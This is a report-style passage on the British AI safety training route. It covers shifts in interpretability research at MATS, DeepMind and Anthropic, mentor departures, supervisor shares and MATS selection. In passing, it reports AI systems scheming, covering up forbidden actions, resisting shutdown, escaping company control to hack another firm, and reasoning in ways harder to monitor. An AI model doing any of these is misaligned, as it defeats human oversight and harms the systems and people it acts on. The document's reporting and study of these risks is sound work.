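The index doesn't identify fellows, so the 32 papers include work with university students who may never have joined MATS. They also exclude papers not published by a conference or journal in the index. Some papers could have been classified differently. The paper on whether models know about a person or thing used SAEs but counts under internal structure. One on crosscoders studied what chat training changes in a model, so it could have counted as fine-tuning. Neither change would alter the main result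 that SAE papers fell from 7 of 12 in 2025 to none of 5 in 2026.

None of the five papers from 2026 is about SAEs, but all five appeared at one conference, ICLR, so an SAE paper could still appear at a later one. The dates are consistent with fellows' topics changing in response to the team's new agenda. Submissions to ICML 2025, where five of the seven SAE papers appeared, closed in January 2025, before the team published its negative results. Submissions to ICLR 2026 closed in September 2025, after the team had published them.

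The subjects of the papers changed more slowly than Nanda's opinions. According to the MATS page for his stream, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, and does less basic science and more work on real safety problems. Wiblin, introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead". Yet newcomers published more SAE papers with Nanda in 2025 than in any other year. Some of the papers had been started long before, and at least three of the seven tested or questioned SAEs instead of improving them.

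The stream's description has changed too. For the winter 2023-24 cohort, Nanda asked applicants to work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. By September 2026, MATS was telling applicants that they might examine a model's internals or simply read its written reasoning, alter it and see what happens, using "whatever is the right tool for the job". It also listed AI control and monitoring alongside interpretability as his subjects. The 2026 papers match the newer description much better.

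Students at British universities took up the new subjects early. Constantin Venhoff of Oxford was first author of one of the two 2025 papers on written reasoning, and one of the two 2026 papers on fine-tuning is by Anna Soligo of Imperial College London.

### Did the mentor cause the change?

Newcomers may have changed research topics because Nanda steered them, because he attracted people who already agreed with him, or because everyone in the field was looking at the same evidence.

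The evidence alone could account for the fall in SAE papers. Christopher Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, cites the finding that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a separate test of ways to steer and examine models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, which supports the DeepMind team's complaint about its old measure. Astral Codex Ten describes a wider loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results.

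Newer models also gave researchers new subjects to study. Researchers could not have written much about long written reasoning in 2023, because few models produced it. Nanda and colleagues gave the new subjects as one reason for changing their research agenda. Newer models show signs of scheming and recognise when they are being tested, and older models offered little such behaviour to study.

But the evidence doesn't show what to do instead. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a post by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's scheme for newcomers. They were developing a new kind of SAE, which they introduced as a valuable tool. They could have read the same negative results as Nanda's fellows, but they worked in a company whose interpretability team had built much of its research on SAEs. One post is limited evidence,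 but it suggests that what newcomers study depends partly on whose programme they join.

This doesn't separate steering from self-selection. People who disagree with Nanda can drop out at several points in his selection process, even if he never tells anyone what to study. The jobs on offer may push fellows in the same direction. Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* include a notice by Conmy and Nanda that the safety team was hiring for applied interpretability, which gives fellows who hope to work there a reason to study it.

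One could tell the two apart by comparing the subjects applicants proposed with the subjects of their eventual papers, and by looking at what rejected applicants did next. If Nanda mostly attracts people who already agree with him, they would have studied similar things without him, provided somebody else had given them a place. But if he changes their minds, the mix of subjects in British AI safety depends on him much more.

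Newcomers also influenced their mentors. They did much of the work that counted against SAEs, and three former fellows helped write the new agenda. Nanda had chosen all three, though, and he and Rajamanoharan co-authored the sparse-probing study. Judging by the counts and dates, Nanda probably had more effect on what his newcomers took up than on what they dropped.

### Anthropic moves the same way a year later

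On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

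The DeepMind team and Lindsey gave partly different reasons. The team had stressed its disappointment with older methods, while Lindsey stressed demand. Anthropic needed to explain why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey also worried that reading models' written reasoning would stop working as a check. Anthropic had found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, DeepMind's advice to read the reasoning first will be less useful, and newcomers who have mainly learned to do that may have to go back to studying models' internals.

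Two large teams reached much the same position, which gives some support to the view that the field is following the evidence, but less than if the teams had been independent. Lindsey had commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, which used his team's work as its main example. Both teams also work for companies that sell AI models and have to deal with those models' misbehaviour, and this shared problem could have led them to the same position as easily as shared evidence.

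### Goodfire's opposite bet

Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on direct understanding too soon. They had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts actually start with one concept and then add related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

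He went back to a famous neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, because it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it.

In a preliminary check of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warned that the figures depend on what counts as one function rather than several.

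In 2023 his project at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different measures, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautioned against reading them as a jump from one to the other. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is still a large improvement, although the standard for an acceptable explanation may have changed along with the tools.

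Nanda found the work interesting but, IBTimes UK reported, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked mixed. He also told Hindustan Times that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection holds even if the 90% figure is right, because a safety check has to cover combinations of neurons too.

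Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire had not yet published the technical paper behind the language-model results. His employer also has an interest in his optimism, since he works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

If he is largely right, Nanda's stream will have moved away from a promising subject. Four of the 32 papers counted mention neurons in their titles, all from 2024 or earlier. Nanda could change his mind again, as he did about SAEs, but his fellows would need time to follow.

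### Are company researchers good people to set the agenda?

Nanda and his colleagues said that working at DeepMind gave them access to the most advanced models, their training data, and a lot of computing power. They considered this when choosing their own projects, but believed their general approach also suited people outside the companies, partly because simple methods need less equipment. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the approach particularly suited large laboratories, since a big team has the resources to attempt a series of impressive tasks.

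Such mentors learn early which methods fail on current models. A fellow who plans to spend three months on a new kind of SAE can avoid most of that work if the mentor already knows that a probe needing little compute is enough. Fellows benefited from this kind of knowledge after 2025, though by then the DeepMind team had published the main results.

The advantage is also limited to the mentor's own company. Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models kept resisting shutdown under instructions that had stopped Gemini from doing so. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they couldn't properly investigate this because those models were closed to them.

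Others worry about too much agreement. In 2024, MATS was concerned about how much interpretability its fellows were doing. A commenter on the pragmatic post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, welcomed DeepMind's change of course and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah for letting one approach dominate the field for years. The complaint would apply equally to a field that followed Nanda in the new direction.

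Nobody seems to have argued in print that DeepMind mentors steer fellows towards Google's problems. Nanda and colleagues came closest when they asked themselves whether they were saying all this because they needed to prove their usefulness to Google. They answered no, because they had a lot of autonomy and because people outside the companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. The outside support is the stronger part of their answer, since an employee could hardly have said yes.

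Judging by their titles, none of the five papers from 2026 is about a Google product. They deal with problems that every developer of language models has, and Google's competitors can read them. Google's influence is easier to see in the standards. Nanda and his colleagues warned that each extra layer of complexity is a burden, especially in techniques that run in a live product, and added, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." That is good advice for a company's engineers but a poor reason for a student to avoid a complicated idea that might be true.

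People elsewhere have kept working on the older goal. David Bau, who had commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, replied with an essay called *In Defense of Curiosity*, and a post called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after DeepMind's. In January 2026 other researchers released AlgZoo, a collection of unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Nanda's first fellows used to reverse-engineer tiny models of this kind, but a newcomer who wants to study them now would do better with a different mentor.

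## 2026: Mentors change employers, and how much of the British route runs through DeepMind

Three of Nanda's former fellows helped write the DeepMind team's December 2025 agenda, and within a year all three had left the company. Arthur Conmy joined Anthropic, Josh Engels joined METR, an independent body that tests AI models, and Bilal Chughtai resigned, saying he would next help more people work on the risks of AI. Nanda stayed at DeepMind. The number of London newcomers with a DeepMind mentor now depends a good deal on how mentors who have left are counted.

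### Why they left

Engels wrote on 12 September 2026 that he had left DeepMind three weeks earlier. DNA India (2026) reported that he had enjoyed his work there and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried that several companies are trying to build AI that can help create more capable versions of itself, while researchers still don't know how to make such systems reliably safe. He thinks there is a real possibility of serious harm within five years. At METR he plans to study how AI systems develop misaligned behaviour and whether existing safety measures work.

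Chughtai announced on 14 September that he had "recently resigned", without giving a date. Hindustan Times, which describes him as based in London, reported in *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* that he thinks companies may within a few years build AI that far exceeds human abilities in every domain. He isn't confident that such systems would do what people want, and he wrote that AI was becoming more capable much faster than researchers were learning to align it. His example was the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and stop racing each other.

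Both men's reasons would apply at any company building the most advanced AI, and neither outlet reported a complaint about DeepMind's safety team. Conmy moved to a competitor building the same kind of AI, and MATS gives no reason for his move. The three departures therefore have no obvious common cause that would help a programme predict which mentor might leave next.

They were part of a wider outflow from DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported estimates by the British firm Zeki Data. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, according to Zeki. Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind in August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*).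 Zeki's figures cover the whole company, so safety staff may have left at a different rate.

In September 2026 MATS still listed Nanda as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, and in October IBTimes UK described him as leading interpretability there.

### A stream that changed employer

When Conmy worked at DeepMind, MATS said that his stream tested interpretability techniques on current and future safety problems. It listed three research areas that he found promising: interpreting models that reason in writing, getting ordinary models to show strange behaviour, and studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. MATS's description after he moved to Anthropic lists the same three areas in the same words. He still mentors in London.

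Someone applying to Conmy would therefore have seen the same research offered before and after his move. His advice may change more than his description does, because he helped add probes to Gemini at DeepMind, and his knowledge of that system will go out of date while he learns what Anthropic's engineers need. His fellows also now have a referee at Anthropic instead of DeepMind.

Whether DeepMind lost a stream depends on what is counted. Conmy's fellows no longer have a DeepMind employee as their mentor, but he learned to supervise from Nanda, draws on Nanda's selection process, and has kept the research subjects he had at DeepMind.

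### Nanda's share of MATS

Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS fellows by September 2026. That is about 10% of the 631 alumni MATS counted in its call for winter 2027 applicants, which closed that month. His MATS page also gives "about 50 alumni", perhaps because some of the 60 had not finished, and this would put his share at 8%. An earlier MATS count, of 446 fellows trained over four years, would put it at about 13%, but that comes from the call for summer 2026 applicants, which closed in January, some eight months before the date of Nanda's figure.

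Nanda's share of a single MATS cohort has more than halved. In winter 2023-24 he took ten of 63 fellows, or 16%. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, about five times as many mentors as in winter 2023-24. Nanda's stream had about eight places, or 7%.

Nanda isn't DeepMind's only mentor at MATS, so DeepMind's share of the programme is higher than his. For the autumn 2026 cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, several DeepMind researchers offered a joint stream on scheming, controlling and monitoring AI systems, and tests for loss of control. MATS said the stream would probably run in London. One mentor described a hands-off approach of proposing about five projects and meeting fellows for 30 to 60 minutes a week. Another wanted teams of two or three to choose from a fixed list of projects and warned them not to expect to work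 on their own ideas. The mentors planned to present their projects together and might supervise some jointly.

MATS takes place mostly in California, so Nanda's 10% of all alumni and 7% of a cohort are not shares of trainees in Britain. Most MATS fellows spend the research phase in Berkeley, and *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* gives Berkeley as the location for his winter 2026 group too.

MATS can arrange an American J-1 visa but offers no visa support to fellows who choose its London office, even though London is its fallback for people who can't get into the United States. LASR Labs helps with visas through Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme. Foreign newcomers without the right to work in Britain may therefore find it easier to train in London through LASR.

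DeepMind's share of the London fellows can't be calculated from MATS's published figures, which don't include how many fellows work in London or how many of those have a DeepMind mentor. Suppose that 30 of the 120 fellows worked in London. Nanda's eight fellows would make up 27% of that group if they all worked there and none of it if they were all in Berkeley. Either way, they would make up 7% of the whole cohort.

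Some fellows come to Britain only for the extension phase, which MATS held "in London by default" for a 2025 cohort. Fellows can now choose between Berkeley, London and remote work. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows continue to the extension. A fellow who spends 12 weeks in Berkeley and then six months or more in London does most of the fellowship in Britain, but would be counted in California if only research-phase places were included.

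### Who supervises in London

The table shows the latest cohorts. The MATS rows have many gaps because the programme lists its mentors' employers but not the number of mentors from each. LASR lists the supervisors for its current and previous cohorts together, so its row covers both.

| Programme | Places | Supervisors | DeepMind | UK AISI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026, all sites | 120 | 100 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
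| MATS, summer 2026, London only | not given | "a few" in Britain | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| MATS, winter 2027, London only | not given | at least 5 streams | Nanda | not given | Conmy | not given |
| LASR, current and previous cohorts | teams of 3 or 4, number not given | 9 named | 3, one shared with FAR.AI | 3 | 1, shared with Cambridge | 2 |
| Pivotal | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
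| ERA | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |

LASR's three DeepMind supervisors are Callum McDougall, Bartosz Cywinski and Stefan Heimersheim, who also works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. David Africa, Magda Dubois and Satvik Golechha work at UK AISI, on three different teams. The remaining three are Felix Hofstätter of Apollo, Andrew Draganov of Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, whom LASR now lists under both Cambridge and Anthropic.

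DeepMind staff therefore make up a third of the named supervisors, or 28% if Heimersheim counts as half. With only nine names, each person accounts for about 11 points of the share, and LASR may have had other supervisors it didn't name.

Two of the six supervisors LASR announced for summer 2025, Mary Phuong and David Lindner, came from DeepMind, the same share as a year later. Three others came from AISI. Only the sixth, Krasheninnikov, is also on the newer list. LASR replaced nearly all of its supervisors in about a year and still drew a third of them from DeepMind, so it seems to depend more on the company as a source of supervisors than on any particular person there.

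That could change with the next round, which runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027. LASR had not announced the supervisors when it invited applications, but said it tends to work with people from DeepMind, AISI, Apollo and leading British universities.

Counting governance fellowships would lower DeepMind's share of the British route. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, runs one in London. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows will spend 18 January to 9 April 2027 on a research project of their own choice. Like LASR's fellows, they are entering AI safety in Britain, but DeepMind's technical safety researchers are less suited to supervising them.

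### A low estimate and a high one

LASR's nine supervisors and the five MATS streams known to be in London make a rough pool of 14. The count mixes LASR's 2026 cohorts with MATS's winter 2027 cohort and includes each stream once even if several people run it. It also assumes that Nanda's and Conmy's streams are among the five, which is likely since MATS places both men in London.

| Who counts as DeepMind | Number | Share |
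|---|---|---|
| Current staff only | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Also former staff (Conmy) | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Also two AISI supervisors whose team leaders may be Nanda's former fellows | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The last row relies on a weak connection to DeepMind. Nanda said in 2025 that two of his former fellows led research teams at UK AISI, but he didn't name the teams. If they led two of the three teams that supplied LASR's supervisors, two of those supervisors would have a boss whom Nanda had trained. Counting that connection would also require checking who trained everyone else's bosses, so 36% is a more reasonable upper figure for this pool.

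If Nanda's winter 2027 fellows went to Berkeley, as his 2026 group was due to, his stream would drop out of the pool and the low estimate would be three of 13, or 23%.

Counting fellows instead of supervisors makes Nanda matter more, because his stream is so large. MATS reported that the median fellow in its summer 2024 cohort had a mentor with one other fellow. Suppose each of the other four London streams also has two fellows, Nanda has eight, and each LASR supervisor has one team of four. LASR would have 36 places, 12 of them under DeepMind staff, and MATS would have 16 places in London, eight of them under Nanda. DeepMind's share would be 20 of 52, or 38%. With LASR teams of three, it would be 40%. If Nanda's fellows were in Berkeley and LASR teams had four, DeepMind's share would fall by about 11 points, to 12 of 44, or 27%.

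These calculations leave out Pivotal, ERA and GovAI. If those programmes together had another 14 supervisors, none of them from DeepMind, the low estimate would halve to 14%. This is a hypothetical case, and some DeepMind staff may well supervise there. For technical research alone, a quarter to two-fifths seems the most defensible range. DeepMind's share of the whole British route, including governance, is probably smaller.

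The range also depends on how an entry route is defined. None of these counts includes a newcomer who learned interpretability at ARENA and got a job at Apollo without doing a fellowship, or a doctoral student whose DeepMind mentor has no connection with a programme.

### What a programme loses when a mentor leaves

Mentors who change employer can keep mentoring. Conmy has done so, and Krasheninnikov, who was at Cambridge when he first supervised at LASR, can too. METR also supplies MATS mentors, so Engels could supervise newcomers from his new job there. These moves may even help former fellows, because their referee then has colleagues at another organisation that hires safety researchers.

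A mentor who stops altogether is a bigger loss, though the places are easy to fill. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when the programme expected to have room for 80. A departing interpretability mentor's places could go to someone who studies something else, which would change what fellows work on even if the number of fellows stayed the same.

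Replacing Nanda would be much harder than filling his eight places. His exploration phases for the winter and summer 2026 cohorts gave about 64 people five weeks of his teaching in one recruiting year. In the summer 2025 round, more than 20 of about 32 participants got a mentor or a paper through the phase, including people he helped but did not take on. If MATS gave his eight places to four mentors with two fellows each, it would still lose nearly all of this teaching and help.

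Conmy is only a partial backup, because he would have to find more of his fellows another way if Nanda stopped running the sprint.

If a mentor quits or becomes too busy in week ten, a fellow already in the programme can lose the endorsement on which an extension largely depends. Reviewers also judge the fellow's research plan without knowing whose it is, which probably helps most when the project was going well and the only problem was the mentor's absence.

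Mentors also bring their employer's rules with them. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reported that in 2025 DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. Staff found it harder to publish studies that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. If DeepMind applied such an embargo to a fellow's paper, the delay would be twice as long as the fellowship. No such case is known, and the risk is lower for fellows who study public models than for those who want to test Gemini. But a programme with mentors from several employers is less exposed to any one company's publication policy.

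### How MATS now selects fellows

MATS has moved away from letting each mentor run a separate selection. Summer 2026 was its first cohort with fully centralised application review, after a partial version for the previous cohort, according to an unsigned analysis apparently written by the programme's own staff (MATS, 2026).

About 2,200 people applied. A language model graded a first screen and then scored the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria. For the empirical track, meaning research by experiment on models, MATS gives the formula:

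score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills such as communication. T is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). R is multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they chose, by 0.85 if it comes from a neighbouring field, and by 0.60 if it comes from a distant one.

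Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, and an applicant gets 8 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 8 for software, 7 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The technical score is 3 + 2.4 + 1.4, or 6.8. If the research is directly relevant, the total is 4 + 2.38 + 1.05, or 7.43. If the research is equally good but in chemistry, and the graders treat that as a distant field, the research score drops to 4.8 and the total to 5.83.

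The top 600 or so then applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 on a waiting list.

Applicants are now better protected if a mentor withdraws, because they can apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks that accept them, and one set of tests covers every stream. Under the old system, someone who had spent weeks on a single mentor's test could have lost all that work. Three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 cohort, for reasons not given in the analysis.

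For winter 2027, MATS required written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who reached the empirical track's assessments took one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours, and then ranked the streams they wanted. Mentors still ranked applicants, often after their own interviews or work tests, but they saw only those MATS had already selected. MATS combined both sets of rankings to decide the offers.

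It is less clear that central selection picks better fellows. The unsigned analysis compared scores on CodeSignal, an automated coding test, with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts the test predicted admission quite well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This may be partly because weak coders never got in, which leaves little variation to compare. The staff recommended giving the test less weight.

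Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, including the partly centralised one. So MATS seems to have taken some of the selection away from mentors without making the fellows worse, though the mentors who gave the ratings also chose the fellows. There were no ratings for the fully centralised cohort when the analysis appeared in May 2026.

The relevance multiplier works against chemists, traders and other unusual applicants, but they can prove themselves on a task like Nanda's. If the route depended less on individual mentors, it could therefore be harder for them to get in, unless mentors went looking for them.

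Nanda's stream is also outside the central system. He opens applications earlier than other mentors and runs his own selection in parallel, and the analysis leaves him out of its comparisons between streams. The new arrangements therefore help his stream least, although it depends most on one person. If he withdrew during an exploration phase, MATS would have about 32 participants to place, many of whom would not have taken its standard tests.

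### Research time without a mentor

The Residency funds research that doesn't depend on a mentor. MATS will take up to 30 people a year, in three tracks. Bridge is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety from other fields, and for MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier AI company. Anchor is a two-year staff post for people who want an alternative to a PhD or a postdoctoral job. Incubation is for people founding a new organisation or research agenda.

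Residents keep control of their research agenda, so they can carry on if a former mentor changes employer or loses interest in the subject. Someone who worked on sparse autoencoders with Nanda, for instance, could apply to continue after his team gave them up. But MATS wants Residents with a substantial body of work and says the Bridge track is not for people new to research, so newcomers still need a mentor first. The first Residents start in early 2027, so it is too early to know how many will come from fellowships or work in London.

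The Residency, with 30 places a year, is also small compared with the fellowship. The summer 2026 cohort alone had 120 fellows, and if three-quarters of them continued, 90 people would be in extensions that depended on a mentor's support. The Residency could take only a third as many, and its places are also open to people who have never been to MATS.

### Other employers, and Anthropic in particular

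Recruiting mentors from more employers is the simplest protection against a change at any one of them. Besides DeepMind, MATS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI, GovAI, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo, Goodfire and RAND among its mentors' employers. In London, it also has a theory stream, largely unrelated to DeepMind's safety work, on estimating mathematical quantities by reasoning about their structure instead of by random sampling.

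Some of the variety could disappear as mentors change employers. Anthropic is the most common destination for researchers leaving DeepMind, and it already has a large part in MATS. Its researchers share one application and pitch projects to fellows at the start of the programme. Fellows try projects for about a week and state their preferences, and whoever pitched a project supervises it. If one of these mentors leaves, a colleague who already attends the project's meetings may be able to take over. DeepMind's joint stream may offer similar protection, but Nanda's stream, as he describes it, does not.

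Counting Krasheninnikov, four of LASR's nine named supervisors (44%) work wholly or partly for a frontier AI company. If a DeepMind supervisor moved to Anthropic and kept supervising, DeepMind's share would fall from 33% to 22%, but the share from frontier companies would stay at 44%. A programme worried about losing DeepMind staff might be content with that, but one worried that companies have too much say over safety research would have to recruit from AISI, the universities and the independent organisations instead.

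AISI is the obvious alternative in Britain, since it already supplies as many LASR supervisors as DeepMind does. But it is also a single employer, and the government funds it and sets its priorities. LASR's two-year record suggests that it can replace individual AISI supervisors easily enough. It would be much harder to replace all of them if a minister stopped AISI staff from supervising outsiders, or to replace all of DeepMind's if Google did the same.

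The programmes also share organisers. According to MATS, its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, sits on LISA's board and advises Pivotal.
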